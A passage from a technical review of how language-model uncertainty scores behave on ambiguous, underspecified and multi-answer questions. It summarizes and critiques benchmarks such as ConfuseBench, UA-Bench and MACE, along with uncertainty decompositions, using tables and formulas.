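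For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives nearly the same value for ambiguous cases (0.73) and ordinary errors (0.72). Its verbalized confidence, however, separated correct answers from ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.92, but from ambiguous cases with an AUROC of only about 0.65. So the claim that ambiguity deflates uncertainty holds for only some combinations of model and method.

The calculation also shows that PRR is hard to compare across settings, because it depends on the share of wrong answers. Adding 539 underspecified questions raised that share from 5% to 53% for GPT-4.1. The PRR of its sequence probability fell from 0.495 to 0.424, while the AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share, rose slightly. Some of the apparent drop in performance from ambiguity therefore comes from the changed mix of right and wrong answers. The drop on multi-answer questions is harder to explain this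 way, at least for the larger models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of all 16 methods fell by at least 0.17 on those questions.

### Did the rewriting change the difficulty?

If the three versions differed only in their source of uncertainty, a model would be about equally accurate on the single-answer and multi-answer versions. The accuracies are close, but the way they differ is informative.

| Model | Single-answer accuracy | Multi-answer accuracy |
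|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% |

The three smaller models did better when any item on the list counted as correct. This makes sense because a model can answer such a question with the most famous item, while the single-answer version may require an obscure one, since the researchers chose the target at random.

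The two stronger models did worse on the multi-answer version. One possible reason is that the clue in the single-answer version helps a model that knows a lot. Another is that some of the answers marked wrong were correct. The annotators confirmed that the listed answers fitted the question, but their guidelines didn't ask them to check that the list was complete, so a model that confidently names a valid but unlisted item is marked wrong.

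Such grading errors would matter most for models that make few real mistakes. GPT-4.1 got only 44 multi-answer questions wrong, so ten valid but unlisted answers among them would noticeably weaken any uncertainty score. A person regraded 150 multi-answer responses and agreed with GPT-5 on 99.3% of them, but used the same guidelines and saw only responses from the three smaller models. The study's explanation is that larger models know more of the valid answers and so spread their probability more widely. Both effects could be at work, and checking the 44 answers by hand would show how much grading errors contribute.

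Small numbers are also a problem for the single-answer questions. GPT-4.1 made 28 errors on them, and its high PRR of 0.855 depends on how it ranked those 28.

### Is answering an ambiguous question a mistake?

Models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the underspecified questions, and three of the five never did. *Why Don't You Know?* calls these responses uninstructed, meaning that the prompt didn't mention the option of asking. But the prompt also told the model to reply in one sentence and to "Provide only the answer", so asking which region the user meant would have violated the instructions.

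The low rates are therefore weak evidence of whether models notice ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask for clarification. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which of its questions are ambiguous, and ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, none newer than GPT-4.1. When asked to answer the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of them. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, on up to about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

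When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. These figures overstate their ability somewhat, since several models also called most of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 erred the other way, recognizing about 90% of the clear questions but no more than 27% of the ambiguous ones. Still, the models could detect ambiguity to some extent, even though their answers didn't show it.

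Whether the grading is fair depends on what the uncertainty score is for. Suppose a chatbot's software uses the score to choose between showing the answer and asking the user for clarification. The score must then be high whenever the user's question is ambiguous, whatever the model wrote, and it doesn't matter that nobody told the model it could ask. For that purpose, marking every committed answer wrong is reasonable.

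It is less fair to verbalized confidence, because the model has to state the probability that its guess is correct, and a guess at an ambiguous question may well be what the user wanted. Another example in GPT-5's instructions starts with a question about the first club to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup, which was Juventus. The ambiguous version replaces the names with "all three of those tournaments" but keeps the reference to UEFA, the body that governs European football. Most football fans would guess which tournaments were meant and answer Juventus, with good reason to be confident. The annotators were supposed to catch questions with one dominant reading, and the number of edits suggests they caught many. On any they missed, a model would score worse for being justifiably confident.

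*Why Don't You Know?* never ran the obvious comparison, which is to repeat the test with a prompt that allows questions.

### Ambiguous to which model?

The annotators judged whether a question was ambiguous, but a model's uncertainty also depends on what it has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a model has learned only about the 2016 film, this ambiguity won't add to its uncertainty.

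They therefore define two sets of answers to a question $x$:

$$\mathcal{W}(x)=\{y: p^{*}(y\mid x)>0\},\qquad \mathcal{M}(x)=\{y\in\mathcal{W}(x): p(y\mid x)>0\}.$$

Here $p^{*}$ is the true distribution of correct answers and $p$ is the model's distribution. In practice, an answer belongs to $\mathcal{M}(x)$ only if the model gives it more than a negligible probability. The question has world ambiguity if $\mathcal{W}(x)$ contains more than one answer, and model ambiguity if $\mathcal{M}(x)$ does.

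To estimate the second set, Tang and colleagues have the model list every plausible answer to the question. For each one, the model writes a clarified question that should have only that answer, then answers it several times. If it reliably gives the same answer, that answer counts as part of the model's knowledge. On AmbigQA, larger models reliably gave more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

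Their work also requires a clarified question to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has only one answer, but that answer is not valid for the original question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as the same reading, even if they are worded differently.

Even a well-written underspecified question in the triplets can fail to make a particular model unsure, and a multi-answer question can fail to make its answers vary. The paper that introduced the triplets suggests that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B may know only one valid answer to many multi-answer questions and give it every time. If so, the multi-answer version induced little variability in those two models, which would explain why some of the methods did better on it.

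A model that has learned about only the 2016 film is no safer for the user, because it will answer "Scarlett Johansson" even when the user is asking who voiced the snake in the 1967 film. The user needs a clarifying question whenever there is world ambiguity, but an uncertainty score based on the model's answers can be expected to rise only if there is model ambiguity.

The type of ambiguity also matters. A careful reader notices at once that a phrase like "that region" refers to something missing, but the Jungle Book question looks complete. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the internal workings of abstention, describes a way to write ambiguous questions that look complete. A model takes a clear question and either removes the year, edition or place that fixes the answer or replaces the topic with a name that several famous things share. It should change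 the question as little as possible. The resulting questions are closer to what people type, but their ambiguity is harder to separate from output variability. For example, "Who won the World Cup?", with "in 1998" removed, could be an incomplete question or a request to name any winner.

### Labeling a failure by what repairs it

Researchers can also identify a source of uncertainty by seeing what fixes a model's failure, rather than by designing a question to be uncertain in a particular way. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark along these lines, ConfuseBench. It covers three sources of uncertainty, each with its own remedy: a search for missing documents, clarification for an ambiguous question, and longer reasoning or a stronger model for limited capability.

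The labeling works by elimination:

1. Give the model a question with documents that contain the answer. If it still fails, the source is limited capability.
2. If it succeeds, remove some of those documents at random and add others from a search. If it now fails, the source is missing documents.
3. Separately, obscure the question. If the model fails on the obscured version but succeeds once it has a clarification, the source is ambiguity.

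To obscure a question, GPT-4o represented it as a graph of entities and relations, then deleted or rearranged parts of the graph. Questions from AmbigQA, one of the five underlying datasets, did not need this step. The final benchmark has 650 cases, and each dataset contributed 50 for missing documents, 50 for ambiguity and 30 for capability.

Liu and colleagues also define the three quantities formally. With a question $x$, documents $d$, clarification $c$, answer $y$, the actual model $\theta$ and an ideal model $\theta^{*}$,

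$$U_{\text{capability}}=H(y\mid x,d,c,\theta),\qquad U_{\text{documents}}=H(y\mid x,c,\theta^{*}),\qquad U_{\text{ambiguity}}=H(y\mid x,d,\theta^{*}).$$

Each source of uncertainty is the entropy that remains when a model has everything it needs to answer except one thing. This definition is clean, but it requires an ideal model, which nobody has, so the benchmark has to rely on the failures of real models.

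Repair is an attractive criterion because it ties the label directly to the action a system should take. However, the labels depend on which model failed, a problem Liu and colleagues only partly address by excluding cases that the tested model can already answer. A repair can also work for the wrong reason. Telling a model that the question concerns the 1967 film resolves the ambiguity, but it also adds a fact that may help the model recall the answer. The sources of uncertainty are also not fully separate, as Taparia and colleagues concede about their own scheme. For instance, an ambiguous prompt can flatten the token probabilities and so increase the randomness from sampling.

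Liu and colleagues then asked six models to choose the right remedy for each case. Accuracy ranged from 0.41 for Llama 3 70B to 0.55 for Qwen 2.5 72B, with GPT-4o at 0.49. A model that always chose clarification would score 0.38, because 50 of every 130 cases are ambiguous. Llama 3 70B nearly did that, identifying 97% of the ambiguous cases, 12% of those with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its capability. GPT-4o had a weaker tendency in the same direction, with 76%, 19% and 20%.

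Irrelevant documents caused part of the problem. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the search returns documents about London. The model generates a question about whether the user meant London, when it should have searched again.

Models did better when they first wrote a follow-up question and then considered what kind of answer it called for. If the follow-up only rephrased the original question, the model had probably not understood the task. If it had a single factual answer, a search would help. If several answers were reasonable, only the user could answer it. To distinguish the last two cases, the researchers gave the model a made-up answer and asked for a different one. A model readily replaces "New York" with "London" as the user's city, but tends to repeat a made-up fact when it cannot produce an alternative.

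The procedure raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.61, largely by changing which answers it tended to give. GPT-4o identified 62% of the cases with missing documents, up from 19%, but the share of ambiguous cases it identified fell from 76% to 36%.

### Clarification as a check

Clarifying a question should reduce a model's uncertainty much more when the uncertainty comes from ambiguity than when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) used this prediction to test a way of diagnosing uncertainty.

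They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, then judged whether the disagreement among the ten answers came from an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. The content of the answers can also show the source of the disagreement. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, noting that he served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, noting that he took office in July. Both answers had the dates right, so the disagreement clearly came from the ambiguity of "in 1920".

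Nobody knew the true source for each question, so Nan and colleagues clarified all of them and measured how far the entropy fell.

| Dataset and model | Labeled ambiguous | Labeled both | Labeled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

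The order is as predicted in all four rows, and it stayed the same when Llama 3 8B did the labeling itself. But the differences are modest. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, clarification halved Llama's entropy even on questions labeled as knowledge gaps. Either many labels were wrong or the clarifications supplied knowledge along with the missing detail. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that the test is indirect and can't measure how accurate the labels are.

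To check knowledge gaps, they had the second model name the missing fact or concept, then added a passage about it from a web search. On physics questions where GPT-4o was unsure, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. In a sample of 40 physics and chemistry questions, 23 answers were still wrong after the passage was added, mostly because of faulty logic or slips in long calculations. This supports ConfuseBench's decision to separate missing documents from limited capability. *Why Don't You Know?* groups both under knowledge gaps in its three-way division.

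The triplets are well suited to a clarification test, because every underspecified question comes with the clear question it was made from. One could measure

$$\Delta=U(x_{\text{underspecified}})-U(x_{\text{clear}})$$

for each pair and expect it to be positive where the rewriting worked. A value near zero would be harder to interpret. The model may know only one reading, it may know several and have silently picked one, or the question may not be ambiguous after all. Having the model list every plausible answer, as Tang and colleagues do, would help to tell these apart. *Why Don't You Know?* compares only the overall distributions of scores, so it doesn't show how many individual questions passed.

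### Can models name the source themselves?

Much of this indirect measurement would be unnecessary if a model could report why it was unsure. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on UA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions. For each question, a model could answer, label the question unresolvable, or label it as having an answer that the model couldn't reliably produce without tools.

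The unresolvable questions include math problems with a missing condition and questions without an objective answer, such as what people born deaf hear when they think. The answerable questions are deliberately hard and include mathematics olympiad problems and multi-step factual questions that normally need a web search. The "beyond the model" label is assigned separately for each model because knowledge gaps differ between models. If a model fails to answer an answerable question correctly, its own limits count as the source of its uncertainty.

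Ren and colleagues score each of the two labels separately. Let $M$ be the number of answerable questions that the model failed and $N$ the number of unresolvable ones. If the model attributes $TP$ of the first group and $FP$ of the second to its own limits, then

$$P=\frac{TP/M}{TP/M+FP/N},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{M},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score for attributing uncertainty to the question is calculated with the two groups swapped. A confident wrong answer lowers $R$, because the model should have stated its limits. The results below are percentages for a few of the models.

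| Model | Factual: question's fault | Factual: model's limits | Math: question's fault | Math: model's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
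| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues overstate how well models spot flawed questions when they conclude that models are reasonably good at this and much worse at admitting their own limits. A model that declared every question unresolvable would have $R=1$ and $P=0.5$, giving an $F_1$ of 66.7. Qwen3 8B's 69.8 on factual questions is barely above that, and its 4.0 in the next column suggests it got there by attributing nearly all its uncertainty to the question. A model that never answered and chose between the two labels at random with equal probability would score 50 on both. On factual questions, eight of the 18 models averaged less than 50.

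Accuracy was a poor predictor of this ability. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly in both categories, but its two scores on factual questions averaged about 50.

The drop from 84.8 to 0.0 for Qwen3 235B is the most striking result. The two versions were almost equally accurate on the math problems, but the answers of the one trained to reason at length almost never acknowledged that a problem was beyond the model's ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that such training leads a model to treat problems as solvable and therefore to attribute its failures to the problem. This may be true of that model, but GPT-5 mini also reasons at length and had the highest score of all 18 models in that column. For Qwen3 32B, reasoning raised the corresponding score on factual questions from 55.2 to 65.0.

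Models confused underspecified questions with questions they lacked the knowledge or ability to answer. When a word problem omitted a worker's hourly output, they introduced a symbol for it and then reported that they couldn't solve the problem. When asked which joke an editor had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008, they called the question vague, though it was specific.

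UA-Bench lacks the control that the triplets provide, because its answerable and unresolvable questions come from different datasets. A model could do fairly well by using differences in style, such as those between a question about what deaf people hear and a multi-step factual question. The unresolvable category also covers more than input ambiguity. Its definition includes any question without a unique answer, so a model could label "Name an animal that lives in the desert" unresolvable when it should answer "camel".

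Training on rewritten questions helped models recognize their own limits. Ren and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite math problems by either removing a necessary condition or making the problem extremely hard, much as the triplets vary one question in different ways. They then trained two small models by reinforcement learning. A model earned 1 for a correct answer or a correct label, 0 for admitting its limits when that wasn't the expected response, and −1 for anything else. Qwen3 8B's score for recognizing its own limits rose from 18.7 to 60.8 on math and from 35.6 to 54.1 on factual questions, which it had not trained on. Ordinary training on answerable problems alone lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for recognizing flawed math problems from 68.6 to 21.4.

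## Questions with several correct answers

Agreement among samples can mislead when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two questions, each put to a model twenty times. Asked "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?", the model answers acetaminophen eighteen times. Asked "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?", it answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times, so it is again right eighteen times. Acetaminophen's share of the samples is 0.9 for the first question and 0.3 for the second, although the model is equally reliable on both.

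Token scores are misleading in the same way when a model splits its probability among several valid answers. Whether a better formula could fix this depends on what information the model's probabilities contain.

### Two parts of total uncertainty

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, start from two distributions over answers, with paraphrases grouped together. One is the true distribution $p^{*}$, which covers only correct answers and gives some of them more weight than others. The other is the model's own distribution $p$. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two terms:

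$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^{*}(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^{*})}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\sum_y p^{*}(y)\ln\frac{p^{*}(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's distribution from the true one, which is zero when the two match and grows when the model gives little probability to answers common under $p^{*}$. Calling this term epistemic assumes that the model could in principle represent $p^{*}$, so that better training would remove any mismatch.

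When a question has a single right answer $y^{*}$, the entropy of $p^{*}$ is zero and the epistemic term reduces to $-\ln p(y^{*})$. All the uncertainty then comes from the model not putting all its probability on the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two bounds for this case. Together, the bounds explain why entropy has worked so well on ordinary trivia questions.

The first concerns high entropy. A spread-out distribution cannot give any answer a high probability, including the right one. With three possible answers and an entropy of at least 1.0, for example, no answer can have a probability above 0.55, so the epistemic term is at least $-\ln 0.55$, or about 0.60, whichever answer is right.

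Low entropy gives no such certainty, because the peak may sit on a wrong answer. But a model that is good on average cannot make this mistake often. Let $\delta$ be the entropy below which a prediction counts as confident, $\gamma$ the smallest peak that such a prediction can have, and $\bar{L}$ the average of $-\ln p(y^{*})$ over all questions. Then

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{epistemic}\le-\ln\gamma\,\big|\,H(p)\le\delta\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)}.$$

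An entropy below 0.325 guarantees a peak of at least 0.9. If 80% of a model's predictions are that concentrated and its average loss is 0.3, at least 84% of its confident predictions have their peak on the right answer. If the average loss is 1.9, the formula gives no guarantee. The second bound is therefore of little use on a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where a model can be confidently wrong most of the time.

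### The fire triangle

Both bounds assume a single right answer, but some questions have several. For example, Tomov and colleagues include a question that asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. They estimate the true distribution as 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, which has an entropy of 1.09.

Suppose one model gives exactly these probabilities to these answers. A second model gives 0.35 to smoke, 0.36 to water and 0.29 to nitrogen. The two models are identical by every measure that looks only at the probabilities:

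| | Heat, fuel, oxygen | Smoke, water, nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's answers | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Largest probability | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| KL divergence from the true distribution | 0 | about 3.5 |
| Chance of a right answer | 100% | 0% |

Strictly, the second model's divergence is infinite, because the model gives the right answers zero probability. The figure of 3.5 comes from assigning 0.01 to any right answer that never appears in the samples, as Tomov and colleagues do.

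The short proof of their general result starts with any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers and any score $f(p)$ computed from it. If the true distribution $p^{*}$ equals $p$, the epistemic term is zero. If only the model's least likely answer is right, the term is $-\ln p_{\min}$, which is at least $\ln K$. The score $f(p)$ is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The proof covers any formula based on the same distribution, including, at least approximately, semantic entropy, sequence probability and the graph measures.

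The result applies only to functions of $p$. A method that examines the question or judges the answer can use information that $p$ does not contain. For example, a person can tell from the wording of "Name one component of the fire triangle" that several answers are right, and someone who knows some chemistry can tell that "nitrogen" is not one of them.

Comparing several models is the traditional way to isolate epistemic uncertainty, but it can fail when a question has several correct answers. The usual measure is mutual information, which is the entropy of the models' averaged distribution minus the average of their separate entropies. Suppose three models are asked to name something a fire needs, and each is certain of a different answer: heat, fuel or oxygen. Mutual information is then at its maximum of $\ln 3$, which suggests high epistemic uncertainty. But if the three answers are equally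 common in the true distribution, the models' average matches it exactly. The high value is a false alarm if one is judging the average, but not if one is judging the individual models, since each gives only one of the three correct answers.

Several right answers would cause no difficulty if researchers knew $p^{*}$ in advance. If they knew that three answers were right and equally likely, a model that gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would have an epistemic term of 0.51, and one that gave each a third would have an epistemic term of zero. Low entropy would then be the warning sign, whereas high entropy usually is. But a user's question doesn't come with a label showing which interpretation applies.

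### A test with an estimated true distribution

To test the argument, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known $p^{*}$. They took questions from MAQA and AmbigQA, had GPT-4.1 mini reword them to ask for one answer, and used English Wikipedia to estimate how common each answer is. For each valid answer, they searched an index of 65 million short Wikipedia passages and retrieved those containing both the answer and a keyword from the question.

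A passage can mention both the subject of a question and its answer without stating the fact that connects them. For example, "Steve Jobs was the CEO of Apple" names the man and the company but doesn't establish that he founded it. Tomov and colleagues therefore had Gemma 3 12B check each passage before they counted it. They used each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its probability. For the fire triangle, the shares come from 88 passages. They discarded questions with an answer that never appeared, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

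They then measured how well each score ranked questions by their KL divergence. The measure works like AUROC and gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two questions also has the larger divergence. They used TriviaQA, where each question has a single right answer, for comparison. The table shows the range over six models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each before and after training to follow instructions).

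| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting is the most disappointing method, because its inventors designed it for questions with several answers. It puts a possible answer into the prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes, on the theory that it won't if the model has real knowledge. The probe is a small neural network trained to use the model's activations just before it starts to answer to predict the divergence. On MAQA, the probe did slightly better than semantic entropy for all six models, so the activations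 may contain slightly more information than the answer distribution does.

Tomov and colleagues' summary, "close to random", fits MAQA better than AmbigQA. When they tested only whether a score could separate questions with a divergence above $\ln 1.5$ from the rest, semantic entropy for Gemma 3 12B reached 0.78 on AmbigQA and 0.54 on MAQA. They attribute the difference to the many AmbigQA questions that are nearly single-answer because one answer dominates the true distribution.

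Semantic entropy worked less well for larger models on MAQA. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. When a small model's answers vary, they are often guesses, so entropy still detects missing knowledge. A large model's answers are more likely to vary because several are correct. Model size made little difference on AmbigQA.

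### Is corpus frequency the truth?

A fair coin has a true distribution of outcomes, but it is less obvious that "Name one component of the fire triangle" has a true distribution of answers, or that Wikipedia would reveal it. Tomov and colleagues argue that a perfect model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, so the target distribution has to come from that text. They also cite evidence that models' probabilities on factual questions correlate with these frequencies, but concede that nobody has shown language models approach this distribution as training data grows.

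They checked their estimates in two main ways. First, they repeated the counts on two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored 0.55 on MAQA with Wikipedia, 0.55 with RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile. On AmbigQA, the corresponding scores were 0.66, 0.65 and 0.60. Second, they allowed for small counts by averaging over all the distributions that could plausibly have produced them. This lowered the scores to 0.50 on MAQA and 0.56 on AmbigQA, so noisy counts don't seem to explain the poor results.

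These checks deal with errors in counting, but they don't show that frequency is the right thing to count, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. A model that always answers "oxygen" has zero entropy and is always right, but with 0.01 assigned to heat and fuel, its divergence from $p^{*}$ is 2.2. The ranking test counts this as a confident failure, even though the answer would satisfy anyone who wanted one component of the fire triangle.

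Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-trained models fell to zero on most questions, even those with several right answers. They describe this as undesirable, which it is for a model that is supposed to reproduce a distribution. But a chatbot does no harm by settling on one good answer, and its uncertainty would be zero under a definition based on the loss from a wrong answer.

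The near-chance scores thus show that existing methods don't measure the distance between a model and corpus frequencies. They are weaker evidence on whether the methods can catch wrong answers. In the triplet experiments, which graded answers by correctness, scores got worse on multi-answer questions for the larger models but generally stayed well above chance. The limitation still applies whether the methods are meant to detect divergence or wrong answers, because the proof doesn't depend on Wikipedia and the two fire-triangle models differ in both respects.

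### Varying the number of right answers

Wang and colleagues grade answers by correctness and directly vary how many correct answers a question has. Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 questions in six domains: awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Each domain has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

The questions come from templates such as "Name one person who received {award} between {year} and {year}". Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the rest of the wording. For rivers and languages, the template lists up to three and asks for a country associated with any of them, so the question gets a little longer with each one added.

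With the triplets, valid but unlisted answers could be marked wrong. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues kept only subjects with well-documented records, and ten experts checked the lists for errors and omissions. The drawback of this design is that the questions are formulaic and cover only short facts.

Here are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent. Consistency is the share of twenty samples that agree with the most common answer. Wang and colleagues convert semantic entropy $H$ into a confidence of $e^{-H}$.

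| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Length-normalized probability | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Verbalized confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

As the number of correct answers to a question increases, accuracy rises because there are more ways to be right, but every confidence score falls. Consistency starts 3 points above accuracy and ends 26 points below it. A system that looked up a source whenever consistency was under 50% would do so for many answers the model had right.

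Wang and colleagues' averages seem to give only mixed support to their conclusion that additional correct answers cause severe miscalibration in nearly all methods. From single-answer to six-answer questions, the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy falls from 47 points to 31 for verbalized confidence, from 31 to 14 for P(True), and from 30 to 9 for length-normalized probability. These scores were far too high on single-answer questions, so a small fall in confidence and a rise in accuracy narrow the gap. The gap is only a lower limit on ECE, which the paper doesn't report, but it gives no sign that these three scores become worse calibrated.

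Sampling agreement falls when a question has several correct answers because the samples divide among them. Token probabilities fall for a related reason. A model asked for a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in physics can begin with "Martin" for Martin Perl or "Frederick" for Frederick Reines, so the probability is split between the two names. The entropy of Llama's first token rose from 1.22 on single-answer questions to 1.68 on six-answer ones. P(True) avoids most of this problem because the model judges an answer it has been given and doesn't have to choose among several.

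Model size matters here, as it did on MAQA. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, consistency fell by 0.154 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.056 for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues found that larger models gave substantial probability to more distinct answers, particularly when more answers were correct. Consistency scores therefore penalize larger models for giving probability to more correct answers.

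The problem matters in practice because real users would ask a mix of these questions, and a right answer to a question with six correct answers can get less confidence than a wrong answer to a question with only one. The next table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B on single-answer questions alone and on all four kinds mixed. The first row is Wang and colleagues' own method.

| Score | Single-answer | All four mixed |
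|---|---|---|
| Semantic Confidence Aggregation | 0.805 | 0.767 |
| Consistency | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| P(True), with sampled answers shown | 0.760 | 0.711 |
| P(True) | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.584 | 0.558 |

Most methods lose 0.05 to 0.07 on mixed questions, which is too small a drop to call a "collapse", as Wang and colleagues do. Consistency is still far better than chance, and better than P(True) was on single-answer questions. P(True)'s ranking also worsens about as much as semantic entropy's does, even though its average hardly moves.

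### Adding up the answers

The proposed repair, Semantic Confidence Aggregation, rests on the idea that a model should get credit for all its plausible answers and not just for the most common one. The method samples twenty answers $s_1,\dots,s_{20}$, groups them by meaning and adds up the probabilities of the samples in every group that passes a threshold. A threshold of zero worked as well as a tuned one. In that case the grouping has no effect, and the score is simply

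$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{20}p(s_i).$$

Repeated samples count each time they appear, so this is not the total probability of the answers. If every answer has only one wording, an answer with probability $p(a)$ turns up about $20\,p(a)$ times and adds $p(a)$ each time, which gives an expected score of

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=20\sum_a p(a)^2.$$

A model that puts all its probability on one answer scores 20, one that splits it evenly between two answers scores 10, and the fire-triangle model scores 6.7. The method still penalizes a model for having several good answers, but it distinguishes some cases that consistency doesn't. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest over fifty answers at 0.01 each has a consistency of about 0.5, the same as the model with two good answers, but its summed score is 5.1 rather than 10.

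That may explain the improvement, which is modest. The summed score reached 0.767 on the full mix, against 0.753 for consistency, and there was almost no improvement on single-answer questions. On 500 single-answer questions from Natural Questions, consistency did better, with 0.780 against 0.756. The summed score also beat the best existing method on the mixed questions for several smaller models, including Qwen 2.5 7B (0.771 against 0.754).

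Wang and colleagues also tried versions that first convert the groups' probabilities into shares of their total. Without a threshold, these shares always add up to 1, so every question gets the same score and AUROC is exactly 0.5. The useful information is in how concentrated the probability is, which entropy also measures.

The repair therefore cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their probabilities are the same. A model that answers "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" gets the same score, 6.7, as one that answers "smoke", "water" and "nitrogen". The sum also measures uncertainty, not confidence, so if a model asked for a desert animal sometimes names a camel and sometimes a penguin, both answers get the same score.

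The scale is another problem because a score that can reach 20 isn't a probability. A score of 6.7 can't be read as a chance of being right without first fitting a conversion on graded answers. Wang and colleagues call their method a form of calibration, but they test it with AUROC, which doesn't depend on the scale. No one has tested whether a converted score would have a low ECE on mixed questions.

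### Asking for the whole list

Another approach is to change the request so that the model doesn't have to choose one correct answer. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2025) built the *MAQA* dataset for experiments that took this approach. It has 2,042 questions: 642 on world knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on common sense. In its original form, each question asks for every answer, such as all the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*.

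In tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on world-knowledge questions, the highest token probability behind a correct answer fell by about 0.01 for each additional correct answer, from roughly 0.70 with four to 0.58 with sixteen. The sum of the top five probabilities stayed near 0.8. The models seem to have spread about the same total probability across more correct answers.

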